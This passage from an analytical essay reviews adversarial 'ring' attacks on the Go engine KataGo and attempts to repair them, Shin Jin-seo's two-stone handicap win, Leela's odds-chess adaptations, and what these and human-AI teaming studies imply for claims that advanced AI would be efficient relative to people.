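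The researchers also trained two adversaries against the final defender without using the intermediate rounds. One leaves many of its own stones where the defender could capture them immediately. It won 81% of games when the defender used 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096. The other passes for its first few moves, and won 91% of games at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096.

| Network attacked | Attack | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits | Adversary's training compute as a share of the network's |
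|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | ring | – | 47% | – | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | ring | – | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | gift of two stones | 91% | – | – | 6% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | larger ring | – | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| Nine-round defender | ring, ninth adversary | – | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| Nine-round defender | ring, stones left open to capture | 81% | 4% | – | 5% |
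| Nine-round defender | ring, passing at the start | 91% | 5% | – | 9% |

The last column includes the training of any earlier adversary that the new one started from. All the adversaries searched with 600 visits, slightly more than their opponents in the 512-visit games. They won not just because they searched more, since the three that worked only against limited search still won between 13% and 29% of the 512-visit games without searching at all.

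### Wins by hand against the repaired networks

Pelrine studied the new adversaries' games and again tried the attacks without a computer's help. He beat the December 2023 network at 512 visits with the first of the later ring attacks, but he needed more than 20 attempts. Tseng and colleagues estimate that this network was already superhuman at 64 visits. In the game Pelrine won, his final threat against the ring was also a natural move for another purpose, and he thinks this may have kept KataGo from examining the danger.

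The attack with the larger ring was much easier to copy. Pelrine won with it on his third attempt, against the same network at 4,096 visits. The transformer was the easiest engine in the study for him to beat, even at 65,536 visits.

He could reproduce the gift attack only when KataGo did not search. Several attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed. For this attack to work, KataGo has to search that part of the board enough to rate the gift highly, but not enough to reach the moves that follow. The adversary can target this range more precisely than a person can.

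These results suggest that the repairs made KataGo considerably harder for a person to beat. But one win in about 20 attempts is still far more than an amateur could expect from normal play against a superhuman engine. The win at 4,096 visits also shows that a person with the right plan sometimes needed fewer attempts.

### Whether the weakness is shrinking

There is some evidence that the repairs made KataGo harder to exploit. The unrepaired network lost 72% of its games even when it searched ten million positions per move, whereas the December 2023 network lost only 27% at 65,536. The adversary that beat the December network built nearly the same shape inside its ring every time, which suggests that fewer attacks still worked. Wang and colleagues found that an adversary needed more computing to gain each percentage point of win rate against a repaired network. They thought it plausible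 that much more training of this kind would make KataGo impractical to exploit because of the computing required.

Later results did not continue this trend. The attackers' best published win rate at 4,096 visits rose from 47% against the May 2023 network to 65% and then 75% against later networks, although each network had trained on more rings than the one before. The third attack also took the least extra training, 293 GPU-days compared with about 1,100 for each of the other two.

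These comparisons are rough, because an adversary's progress is hard to predict. The original adversary improved little for a few hundred GPU-days, then suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search. The two adversaries that stalled against the nine-round defender might also have found one with more training, so their low win rates at 4,096 visits are weak evidence that the defender was nearly safe. The ninth adversary won 42% of its games against that defender at 65,536 visits, which shows that the defender was still vulnerable.

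Wu thinks it means little which ring attack a particular adversary settles on, because there are so many kinds of ring fight. The ring may have a large eye, a small one or none. The group inside may be alive, dead or unsettled. The ring may be racing an outside group for liberties, making eyes of its own, or both, and its stones may be solidly or loosely connected. These choices alone give

3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 54

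kinds, before one considers the size of the ring or the number of liberties each group has. Ordinary capturing races are just as varied, and some are hard even for professionals, but they come up constantly in self-play. According to Wu, what the network learns from them does not carry over well enough to rings. An adversary needs to find only one or two kinds that the network misjudges, and then has no reason to look for the rest.

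This helps explain how KataGo could improve with every repair and still lose to the next adversary. Training does help against some kinds of ring that it did not include. The first four defenders in the nine-round experiment became steadily better at resisting the attack designed for KataGo's December 2023 network, though none of them had faced it. Later defenders did not improve further against it. The ninth adversary won 36% of its games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits, although it had never played that network before, so two networks that had been through different repairs still shared a weakness.

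Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 5,114 GPU-days, about 18 times as much as training the defenders. Defending against a known attack therefore takes much less compute than finding the next one. A developer might eventually find and patch enough attacks to make KataGo safe in practice, but nobody knows how many that would take.

Whether KataGo is efficient relative to people depends less on these costs than on whether a person could correct its mistakes. Tseng and colleagues use a similar standard, which they call human robustness. An all-knowing observer chooses when a person of ordinary skill takes over from the engine. If the person, without hindsight, consistently gets a substantially better result than the engine would have, the engine is not robust. The standard slightly favors the person, because being asked to take over hints that something is wrong.

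Every repaired network the researchers tested lost to some variation of the ring attack. In most of these attacks, an amateur could capture the small group inside the ring before the ring ran out of liberties, and the researchers say this would work practically every time. The variations make little difference to a person, and someone who has learned to deal with one ring attack can almost certainly deal with the others.

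### Other ways to train an engine

If the trouble is that self-play produces too few rings, a different training method might produce more. Both teams suggest keeping a population of players. One version, policy-space response oracles, repeatedly adds a new player trained to do well against a mixture of the existing ones. DeepMind's StarCraft program AlphaStar learned in such a league. Training would then routinely include a player that specializes in exploiting others, and the engine would have to keep beating it.

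The nine-round experiment was a small step in this direction, with one new adversary per round. Every adversary settled on a narrow set of rings, which suggests that a population would help only if its members found many different kinds. Tseng and colleagues therefore also want faster ways to find attacks, and training methods that let an engine learn more from each attack.

Equilibrium methods search directly for a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Counterfactual regret minimization, which adjusts a strategy according to how much better each alternative would have done, has produced programs that beat professional poker players, but it is hard to apply to games as large as Go. DeepMind's DeepNash uses a related idea and has succeeded at Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces and a game tree about 10^175 times larger than Go's.

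In theory, an exact equilibrium would remove the problem, but an approximate one may not, as Lisý and Bowling's tests of poker programs showed. We also can't infer from success at Stratego how exploitable a Go engine trained this way would be. Both teams suggest these methods for future work and do not report trying them.

Tseng and colleagues mention that an engine could also keep learning while an opponent is trying to exploit it. This would make it harder for the opponent to win repeatedly with one plan.

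### KataGo in 2026

KataGo's public training run is still going. In April 2026, its website announced a very large new network, trained with help from the company ZhiziGo, and it ranks this network as the strongest in the run. The latest network in the run's ordinary series was trained on about 37% more data than the one Tseng and colleagues attacked in 2024. A larger design than the attacked network's appeared in May 2024, but the researchers did not test it because they would first have had to adapt their software.

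KataGo has also moved beyond purely convolutional networks. According to its release notes, version 1.16.5, published in May 2026, added experimental support for training transformers, though the engine could not yet run them. By August the developers had released transformer networks for play. AI Sensei, which sells analysis from these networks, reports in *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* that the strongest one analyzes significantly better at nearly the same speed and misreads complicated fights less often. It does not mention rings.

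Nobody appears to have published a test of the 2026 networks against a newly trained adversary. Tseng and colleagues' transformer shows that changing the architecture does not guarantee safety, but it was a much weaker engine and had never trained on ring positions. Ju and colleagues' mixed networks give some reason to expect an improvement. In the latest published result, an adversary scored 56% against the May 2024 network at 65,536 visits. That adversary needed only 293 GPU-days of additional training, so a small research group should be able to repeat the test.

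## Games in which the human starts ahead

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo 2–1 by playing ordinary Go rather than capturing rings. But he had a two-stone handicap in every game, so he had two stones on the board before KataGo made its first move. This put him about 18 points ahead.

A player who starts that far behind may play every move well and still lose, so the result alone can't show that KataGo made an identifiable error. Chess programs that start without one of their pieces give a better idea of what KataGo might have done differently, because their developers have adapted them to human opponents.

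### Shin's match against KataGo

Shin had five hours for each game and then 30 seconds a move, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move. IT之家's *韩国棋手申真谞再战围棋AI KataGo，受让两子扳平比分* (2026), a Chinese report based on the Korean news agency Yonhap, says KataGo ran on four RTX 3090 graphics cards. The organizers also made KataGo stop calculating while Shin was thinking, according to the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026).

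In 20 seconds, KataGo could still make about 50,000 visits at the speed Wang and colleagues reported for high-end home hardware. That is hundreds of times as many as it needs to surpass the best human in even games. Four cards would allow more visits, though a larger network would run more slowly. Press reports call the program the most powerful Go AI available but do not name its network, so it is unclear whether Shin faced the very large one that KataGo's website announced in April.

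In the first game, on 17 July, a computer initially estimated that Shin had a 99% chance of winning. KataGo surprised him with its opening, and the estimate began to fall after move 70. KataGo was ahead by move 102, and Shin resigned after 245 moves.

Two days later, Shin steered the second game into the flying dagger, the long opening sequence that KataGo had once handled poorly. It lasted until move 53 and filled almost a quarter of the board. This left KataGo less room to catch up, and the estimate was still 99%.

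By move 160 Shin's lead had shrunk to six points, but his estimated chance of winning had not changed. He then cut off some of White's stones in the centre. This raised his lead to eight points but lowered the estimate to 98%, because it made the position more complicated. KataGo counterattacked, and the estimate fell as low as 89%. Shin said afterwards that at one point he thought he would lose. He won by 4.5 points after 290 moves.

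KataGo opened the third game differently, but Shin stuck to his previously revealed plan of avoiding fights and holding secure territory. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), which also draws on Yonhap, describes a game with no fierce fighting in the middle. Shin attacked on move 80, built a large area between the top edge and the centre, and turned it into territory. He won by 11.5 points after 221 moves.

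If the human player started 18.5 points ahead, he gave up 14 points in the second game and seven in the third. That is about a tenth of a point per move in the second game and less in the third. These figures don't measure his accuracy exactly, because he may have given up points for safety, as AlphaGo did against Lee.

Few people had expected him to win the match. According to 观察者网, the Korean newspaper Chosun Ilbo wrote that KataGo had dominated earlier two-stone games against professionals, and people in the Go world had thought even one win would be a success. Lee Sedol says in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Can't stop AI in Go* that he too has lost to AI with a two-stone start.

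천 (2026), in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*, credits Shin with the first win by a professional over KataGo in an official game. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* calls him the first human to defeat KataGo, but Pelrine, an amateur, had already beaten a KataGo bot, even after giving it nine stones.

### Whether KataGo made a mistake anyone could name

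In Shin's two wins, the estimate favoured him throughout, and he won on points. These wins do not look like the cyclic attack, in which KataGo evaluates its position as winning until just before it loses a huge group. Shin used the flying dagger because the sequence was long. It does not seem to have exposed an error either, since the estimate was the same before and after it.

Shin's approach was close to the opposite of Pelrine's. 羊城晚报 observes that when an engine starts a fight or leaves an unsettled group alone, its opponent can be almost sure that it has a good reply. People therefore do best to avoid fights and protect their lead, which amounts to treating the engine as efficient. Shin's caution worked, but a player who always reasons this way would never find out that KataGo sometimes leaves a ring alone because it has evaluated the ring wrongly.

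To show that KataGo was instrumentally inefficient in these games, someone would have to name a strategy that would have beaten Shin more often. There may be no such strategy. If Shin can protect an 18-point lead against any opponent, even a perfect player would lose to him at two stones. He lost the first game, so he can't always do this, but three games are too few to tell how often he can.

In the second game, KataGo followed a long, well-studied sequence that gave Shin few difficult decisions. It might have done better to leave the sequence early and keep more of the board open, even if that lost a fraction of a point. In the first game, Shin's position collapsed after unusual opening moves. Nobody has tested whether leaving well-studied sequences early or playing unusual openings would improve KataGo's results at this handicap.

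The 99% estimate also raises a question about epistemic efficiency. If KataGo gave itself a 1% chance at the start of each game, that was far too low as a forecast of its result against a professional, as anyone who knew its earlier record could have seen. Even in the match it lost, KataGo won one game in three. But KataGo was never trained to predict how often people make mistakes. Its estimate, like AlphaGo Zero's, is for games against a copy of itself, and it may be quite accurate for those.

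### Chess programs that start without a piece

In chess, giving odds means that the stronger player starts without one or more pieces. The developers of Leela have built several programs that give odds, and anyone can play against them on Lichess. By December 2025 these programs had played more than a million games. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman runs them on his home computers.

The table shows some results against strong players. The knight-odds match against Aleksandr Lenderman comes from Leela Chess Zero's *fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (2024). Kaufman reports the match against Nakamura in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*. The other rook-odds results are from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), and the last two rows are from its *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). In queen-for-knight games, Leela starts without its queen and the opponent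 starts without a knight.

| Leela's handicap | Opponent | Time for the human | Points, Leela–human | Leela's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Lenderman, grandmaster | 15 min + 10 s a move | 15–3 | 83% |
| Rook | Nakamura | 3 min + 2 s | 9.5–4.5 | 68% |
| Rook | Grandmasters in the world top 50 | mostly 3 min + 2 s | 44.5–14.5 | 75% |
| Rook | Players with an average rating of 2166 | 90 min + 30 s | 22–9 | 71% |
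| Queen for knight | Felix Xie, international master | 3 min + 1 s | 32–25 | 56% |
| Queen for knight | Jeffery Xiong, grandmaster | 3 min + 1 s | 14–20 | 41% |

Nakamura also lost a fast match at knight odds by 14 points to 2. He expected the larger handicap of a rook to help him more than it did. He drew at queen odds, with even less time.

Xiong was the only winner of the queen-for-knight challenge, which offered $300 to the first titled player to score more than half in 30 consecutive games. Leela had scored over 86% in the first 300 games, mostly against international masters with three minutes each. Kaufman then allowed one extra second a move, which mattered because beating the program took more than 70 moves on average. Several other grandmasters tried with or without the extra time and failed.

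Longer time limits help the human much more than Leela, which usually moves within a second or two. At rook odds, Leela's blitz results against the top grandmasters correspond to a rating of 2909, but its results in Jerusalem, where people had 90 minutes, correspond to only 2321. Kaufman thinks ordinary chess shows a similar but slightly smaller difference between fast and slow games. He estimates that with slow time limits, a player rated about 2400 would break even against Leela at rook odds, and one rated about 2600 would break even at knight odds.

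The Jerusalem event is the most reliable of these tests because the players sat together in a club and competed for prize money. But it included only 31 rook-odds games, and many of the players were young and probably stronger than their ratings suggested. No player won with an accuracy below 97%, as measured by Lichess, which compares players' moves with Stockfish's. Some lost despite starting a rook ahead and playing with over 90% accuracy, which is good by ordinary standards.

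*Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* (Gillen, 2025) covers weaker players and larger handicaps. Gillen downloaded games from Lichess and sorted them by handicap, the human's rating and the time limit. The handicaps range from two knights to a queen and both rooks. Leela overcame these disadvantages more often than he expected from his own games, but he notes that the data may overstate its strength. People who start winning tend to stop or choose a harder handicap, while those who lose keep trying. Many also copy Leela's fast play and use less time than they have.

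A commenter on Gillen's post adds that people may resign too early because the games don't count towards their rating. A single user with a rating in the 1400s also played more than a thousand of the games in which Leela gave up its queen and both rooks, which can distort the results for that whole group. Gillen estimated the rating at which a person would break even for each handicap, but he thought the results were probably a couple of hundred points too high.

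Two other comments give a rough idea of how much practice helps. A player with a blitz rating of about 2470 lost his first few games at queen odds, with five minutes plus three seconds a move, but scored more than half the points over about 70 games. Someone who had played perhaps 15 ordinary games of chess eventually beat Leela when it started without its bishops and knights. He checked every move for danger and traded pieces until Leela had too few left to create difficult problems.

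### How the developers adapted Leela to people

Ordinary Leela trains against copies of itself. A commenter on Gillen's post, who says he is unsure of the details, reports that the odds networks trained against Maia, a family of networks that imitate human players. Leela does not use Maia during its search, so it learns from human-like mistakes in training but does not predict them directly when it plays.

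The developers also changed the search. A setting called contempt makes it choose moves as if Leela were much stronger than its opponent, which favors complicated positions where the weaker player is more likely to go wrong. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler writes that in odds games, finding the best moves matters much less than creating and maintaining tension. Leela often has to accept an even worse position to get winning chances, for example by also giving up a couple of pawns.

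*Search-contempt* (2025) reports that even with contempt, Leela's play at odds improved with more search only up to a point. Beyond that, Leela began to play like the strongest ordinary engines, which are worse at giving odds.

Suppose Leela is considering a trap, and the opponent has two replies. One refutes the trap and wins for the opponent, while the other loses. Early in the search, 60% of the visits may go to the refutation and 40% to the losing reply. With one point for a win, the trap is then worth

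0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.4

As the search continues, it sends more visits to the opponent's better reply. If the refutation eventually gets 99% of the visits, the value falls to 0.01 and Leela abandons the trap. Abandoning it is right against an opponent who searches as deeply as Leela, but may be wrong against someone who would miss the refutation four times out of ten.

The new method, search-contempt, freezes the proportions of the opponent's replies after a set number of visits. Leela can then search more deeply without assuming that its opponent does the same. This improved its results against people online by about 150 Elo points, a difference at which the new version would be expected to score 70% against the old one.

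The improvement came from a false assumption about the best reply, so it should hurt Leela against opponents who find that reply. Leela's strategy at odds depends on its opponents, like always choosing rock against a club that favours scissors. Kaufman (2023) notes in *LeelaKnightOdds* that a version with very high contempt would not be expected to match Stockfish even from a roughly balanced position.

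### When the sounder move wins less often

An engine trained against itself can choose the wrong move against a person, as a small example with invented numbers shows. White is losing and has two possible moves. After the sounder move, Black must find ten easy replies to win. After the riskier move, Black needs only five, but they are hard. In both cases, White loses if Black replies perfectly, but a single wrong reply lets White win.

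Suppose a person finds each easy reply with probability 0.99 and each hard one with probability 0.8, while a copy of the engine finds each reply, easy or hard, with probability 0.999. White's chance of winning is one minus the probability that Black finds every reply.

| White's move | Against a copy of the engine | Against a person |
|---|---|---|
| Sounder | 1 − 0.999^10 = 1.0% | 1 − 0.99^10 = 9.6% |
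| Riskier | 1 − 0.999^5 = 0.5% | 1 − 0.8^5 = 67% |

The engine learns from self-play to prefer the sounder move, which wins twice as often as the riskier one against a copy of itself. Against the person, the riskier move wins about seven times as often as the sounder one. More self-play would not correct this, since the engine has already learned which move is better against a copy of itself.

The riskier move is not always better against people. If q is the person's chance of finding each hard reply, the two moves do equally well when

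q^5 = 0.99^10

which gives q = 0.99², or about 98%. With more time to think, the person may find 95% of the hard replies instead of 80%. White's chance after the riskier move then falls from 67% to 23%. An even stronger player who finds more than 98% of them would be easier to beat with the sounder move, provided he still finds only 99% of the easy replies.

The chess results may not apply to Shin's match, partly because most of the people who lost to Leela at large odds had only a few minutes, while Shin had five hours. He may have found the hard replies often enough that KataGo would have gained little from taking more risks. The first game suggests that KataGo could trouble him, but it won that game without any known adaptation to human opponents.

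According to Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run*, an early version of KataGo also played handicap games well, which was partly why it was popular online. But in training, KataGo still learns mainly what works against itself, and there seem to be no published results from a Go program adapted to human mistakes as thoroughly as Leela.

Whether choosing the sounder move is inefficient depends on the goal, U. If U is the result against a copy of the engine, the sounder move is correct and the person has found no improvement. If U is the result of this game against this person, the riskier move has the higher expected value, and an observer who knows how people play can recognize this in advance. The engine is then not instrumentally efficient relative to that observer.

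The work on Leela shows that, at least in chess, people can name a better general strategy for an engine even when they could not play the resulting games themselves. Leela's developers knew that a person with an extra piece wants to trade and simplify, and that deep search made Leela abandon traps people would fall into. They built a strategy based on this knowledge into Leela, and its results against people improved.

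A similar experiment should be possible in Go. One of the people Lantz interviewed in *go lives* had heard that the wealthy Korean fans who set up Shin's match want to hold one every year against the top-ranked player. If an adapted engine and an ordinary one each played enough games at two stones, with the same hardware and time limits, the difference in their scores would measure how much KataGo loses by playing as if its opponent were like itself.

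## What the games imply for claims about general AI

Yudkowsky defined efficiency with a broader claim in mind, that a sufficiently capable general AI would be efficient relative to all of humanity in every domain. If so, nobody could predict the direction of its errors, whether about medicine, markets or war, or name a plan that would serve its goals better than the one it chose.

### Yudkowsky's case and Christiano's reply

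Yudkowsky argues that a more capable mind could correct any error people can foresee. On Arbital, he adds the condition that the AI must be able to learn a model of the world at least as accurate as any that a person or institution uses. He considers efficiency extremely plausible given enough raw cognitive power, and cites market prices and superhuman game programs as precedents.

Markets are a precedent only for efficient estimates. They set prices but do not choose strategies, so a market cannot be used to design a nuclear plant. Corporations do choose strategies, but often badly. A company's share price may jump when it fires its chief executive, because investors had known for years that keeping him was a mistake but had no way to profit from correcting it. Game programs are therefore the only real precedent for instrumental efficiency, which makes KataGo's failures a bigger problem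 for the argument.

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, replied in the comments that very few arguments about superintelligence depend on epistemic efficiency. He took it to mean roughly being smarter than people in every way, whereas most discussions concern systems that are smarter in some ways. In his view, losing the last human advantage makes it harder for people to do anything useful, but it doesn't change the safety problem or the economic value of AI in kind. Efficiency is therefore sufficient for many interesting outcomes but necessary for almost none. He added that assuming an AI is smarter in every way makes the safety problem easier, and that he was willing to start by assuming efficiency relative to an average college graduate.

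Yudkowsky agreed that efficiency is often a stronger assumption than an argument needs. But he valued it as a short reply to people who predict that a very capable AI will do something foolish even though they can think of a better option themselves. He also wrote that an AI that is efficient in no domain is not relevant, because it could not even play superhuman chess.

KataGo is evidence against that last remark, at least if the remark applies to Go. KataGo was far stronger than any professional in ordinary play, yet beginners could name better moves in positions that an opponent could force on it. The compact reply would also have failed here. If someone had predicted in 2021 that KataGo would let a huge group die when one simple move would save it, we would have doubted this correct prediction under Yudkowsky's rule, because even a beginner can see the better move.

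Christiano's point holds up better. KataGo's flaw hardly affected its strength against opponents who didn't know about it, and a general AI with similar flaws could still be extremely powerful.

### A short proof and its weak premise

Another commenter offered a proof that a superintelligence would be efficient at every task. It has two premises:

- Self-correction: the AI never knowingly keeps a bias. If it knows its estimate is too high, it lowers it.
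- Self-prediction: the AI predicts the remaining errors in its own estimates better than people do.

Suppose a person can predict that the AI's estimate e of a quantity x is off by some amount on average, so that E(x − e) is not zero. Self-prediction means the AI can predict this error too, and self-correction means it would already have adjusted e to remove it. The predicted error therefore can't exist.

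The argument is valid only if "better than people" means better in every case, using everything people know. Being more accurate on average is not enough. Suppose an AI and a person estimate the same quantity with independent errors, and the variance of the person's errors is four times as large. The best way to combine the estimates is to give the AI's a weight of 4/5 and the person's 1/5. If the AI says 100 and the person says 110, the best estimate is

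0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 110 = 102

The person can therefore predict that the AI's estimate is about 2 too low, although the AI is much more accurate. The AI could remove the error by asking the person for his estimate, but until it does, it is not efficient relative to him.

Similarly, a weaker forecaster can help improve a stronger one's forecasts. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes an AI system that was less accurate than busy prediction markets but still had information to add to their forecasts.

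KataGo doesn't satisfy the self-prediction premise. Its creator, David Wu, could predict that it would overrate the safety of rings of stones, but nothing in KataGo predicted this. It roughly satisfies self-correction, since its estimate falls sharply once its search finds the capture.

### Whether learning from mistakes would be enough

An agent that kept a record of its games would soon notice that its estimates of winning were too high. If it really had a 99% chance of winning each of two separate games, it would lose both only once in 10,000 such pairs. After a few losses to the same opponent, it could lower its estimates for games against that opponent and become epistemically efficient in them. It would still lose those games, because it would know that it was probably losing but not which move to change.

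To choose better moves, the agent must work out what its losses have in common. KataGo's developers identified the pattern for it, but their fixes carried over to new kinds of ring less well than a person's understanding does. Learning during use would therefore satisfy the premise only if the agent could generalize from a few failures about as well as people do.

It would also have to do so before the failure that matters. If an opponent rehearses against a private copy, the agent in use first meets the attack in the real game. The agent could prepare by attacking itself. Researchers did this for KataGo over nine rounds, but the ninth adversary still beat the final network in a large share of games.

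Today's general models predict their own errors only moderately well. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) asked models how confident they were in their answers on tasks related to overseeing AI. A correct answer got a higher confidence score than a wrong one 73% of the time for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and 68% of the time for Google's Gemini, compared with 50% for guessing. But the premise is a comparison, so even modest self-knowledge would satisfy it if people were worse at predicting the models' errors.

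### Improving ordinary plans and forcing failures

The claim that a person could improve a flawed AI's ordinary plans does not imply the claim that an adversary could steer it into a failure, or vice versa. People often treat the two claims as one.

In Yudkowsky's parable *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*, a club player offers to team up with an international master so that each can cover the other's weaknesses. The master declines, saying the club player is unlikely to have good advice for him in a serious game. Another character imagines comparing two players in every chess position, with an arrow showing whose move would be better and by how much. About 90% of the arrows point towards the stronger player. She accepts that other masters might find and exploit the master's weaknesses, but not that the club player could.

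Let d(s) be how much a person's choice in situation s would gain over the AI's, and P(s) how often that situation arises in ordinary use. If the person always knew when to step in, he would add on average

Σ P(s) × max(0, d(s))

An adversary, however, needs only to bring about one situation with a large d(s), no matter how rarely it arises on its own.

Endangered rings are so rare in KataGo's ordinary games that a helper who saved every one could raise its winning rate in those games by at most a tenth of a percentage point. But the adversary that created these rings on purpose won 97% of its games against KataGo.

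The reverse also happens. Leela's developers improved its results in handicap games by adapting its strategy to human opponents, but this did not give anyone a new way to beat it. The master in the parable might be right to refuse the club player's help and still lose to him if the club player had learned a suitable plan from a computer.

### Human–AI teams outside chess

Studies of human–AI teams test whether people can improve an AI's ordinary work. The standard summary of the older research, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It compared each team with the person alone or the AI alone, whichever did better.

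The differences here are in Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation. On average, teams of a person and an AI did worse than the better partner alone (g = −0.23) but better than the person alone (g = 0.64). When the person was the better partner, the team beat that person's solo performance by 0.46. When the AI was better, the team fell short of the AI alone by 0.54.

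One experiment in the analysis used the same design for several tasks. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI with 73% and the two together with 69%. People classified birds with 81% accuracy, the AI with 73% and the two together with 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. This judgement mattered because the person had the final say in more than 95% of the systems they covered.

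Most of those systems were simple classifiers that predate today's language models. *Confirmation bias* (2025) also notes that the analysis showed no overall loss or gain when restricted to studies from 2022 and 2023. Better AI might have seemed likely to solve the problem.

A newer analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, suggests otherwise. They used AI agents to find and analyze experiments with generative AI, and had covered 420 papers by October 2026. Human-AI teams again did better than people alone, by 0.53. Only 171 of the 1,955 results could be compared with an AI working alone, and in these the team did worse than the better partner alone, by 0.35. The studies vary widely, and the researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work.

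These averages are weak evidence that the AI systems were efficient. If an AI were efficient relative to its user, the user could match it by accepting all its answers. Teams that do worse than the AI are rejecting good answers, and we cannot tell from their average result whether a more careful person could have improved on the AI's answers.

### Experts who had the AI's advice

Expertise does not reliably solve this problem. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues in which physicians' median score for diagnostic reasoning was 74% with ordinary resources and 76% with GPT-4. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), 95 people received advice from GPT-4 while judging whether tutors had praised students correctly. Experienced tutors often overruled correct advice, while people without tutoring experience followed it more consistently and gained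 more from it. Overall, people advised by GPT-4 were less accurate than GPT-4 alone.

The best recent evidence comes from a randomized study of 101 physicians in *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025; this Wu is not KataGo's creator). Each physician wrote treatment plans for six cases that general doctors might refer to a specialist. They handled two without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4 and two with any resources they liked. The researchers scored the plans against specialists' ratings of thousands of possible actions, weighting errors by the harm they could cause.

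Access to AI improved the plans, but the assisted physicians still scored below the leading models working alone. When they used the AI, they exchanged an average of only 1.8 messages with it and left out many of its good recommendations. If they had added everything it recommended to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the physicians or GPT-5.4 as they had used it.

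GPT-5.4, used in this way, was therefore not efficient relative to these physicians, because they knew useful things it had not suggested. But this comparison uses brief conversations, not the best plan GPT-5.4 could produce. Most severe errors by AI systems in the study were omissions, so a second source of suggestions, human or not, was likely to help. Teams of AI models also did better than single models when a strong model made the final review.

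Shi and colleagues looked more closely at whether people can tell when to overrule an AI. They collected answers to 3,957 questions from 416 online raters and took the most common answer of three raters as the human one. Sonnet was right on 65.3% of the questions and the raters on 62.5%. The raters were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7%, while the opposite happened on 15.5%. Someone who always knew which answer to choose would score

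65.3 + 12.7 = 78.0%

People were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of questions overall, but this figure does not measure Sonnet's inefficiency, because efficiency depends on what an observer can predict beforehand. Knowing the figure was of little use without knowing which questions it covered. The researchers tried many rules for choosing between the two answers, mostly based on how confident each side was. Even when they picked the rule that did best on the test questions in each setting, the results averaged 0.3 percentage points below the better of the two sources. Some settings did show gains, so the models were not efficient everywhere.

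Seeing the AI's suggestions also seemed to make people less useful as a check on it. On questions that Sonnet got wrong, raters were right 36.7% of the time when they worked alone but 20.6% when they saw three possible answers from the model. The researchers caution that the groups were not set up to prove cause and effect.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with GPT-5-mini, a smaller model. People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of questions, but combining their answers raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%. Both studies used online raters instead of specialists, so they can't show how much an expert would add.

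Forecasting experiments have been no more encouraging for teams of people and AI. In *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026), people working alone had an average error score of 14.7, and four AI models scored between 4.6 and 7.1. People who used AI to check a guess they had already made did worse than those working alone, scoring 31.7, though there were only nine of them. In the tournament described in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), people and AI models predicted how new ventures would do. Combining the best expert's predictions with those of the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did not improve on the model's predictions alone. This is closer to a test of efficiency, because the expert could not spoil the result by rejecting good advice. But the study only combined finished predictions, so it does not show how well the expert and the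 model could have done together.

### Cyborg periods

*Cyborg Periods*, an essay from the ACS research group, treats such results as part of a longer process with three stages. In a domain's human period, people clearly outperform AI. In its cyborg period, people and AI have different strengths, and teams of both beat either alone. In its AI period, the human contribution is negligible or harmful. The essay places chess and Go in the AI period and argues that other domains will go through these stages at different times, though some may skip the cyborg period or never leave it.

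People have said the same about programming. In February 2026, Axios' *AI's "centaur phase" consumes Silicon Valley* reported that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had said software engineering was in a "centaur phase". He thought this phase might be very brief, perhaps only a few years.

A commenter on the essay objected that a team can't be worse than its AI, because the person can always play the move the AI suggests. According to another comment, this fails in practice because if the person's advice is much worse in 99.9% of cases, it may be hard to pick out the other 0.1%. People usually lose points by overruling a chess engine for the same reason. The physicians and tutors who did worse than the AI alone could have copied it, but they didn't know they should.

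The same comment distinguishes the periods by the best way to spend $1,000 on a project. In the human period, it is best to spend it all on people, and in the AI period, all on AI. In the cyborg period, some mixture is best, and would still be best if the price of either people or AI changed tenfold.

This test is easier to pass than a test of efficiency. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI succeeds 90% of the time, and that another $10 would raise this to 90.2% if spent on computing or 90.1% if spent on an expert's time. You would spend nothing on the expert, so the domain is in its AI period. But the AI is not efficient relative to the expert, who can still improve its work. An AI that is efficient relative to everyone would get no benefit from their advice, even if it were free.

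The 2024 meta-analysis roughly fits the idea of a cyborg period, since teams did best when the person was still the stronger partner. It also suggests that the period often ends around when the AI overtakes the person. It probably lasted longer in chess, where teams still had an advantage between 2005 and 2008, even though engines were already stronger than any human. But freestyle players had chosen to compete and practised directing several engines, while the physicians sent their AI about two messages per case. Laboratory results may therefore make cyborg periods look shorter than they would be for people who practise.

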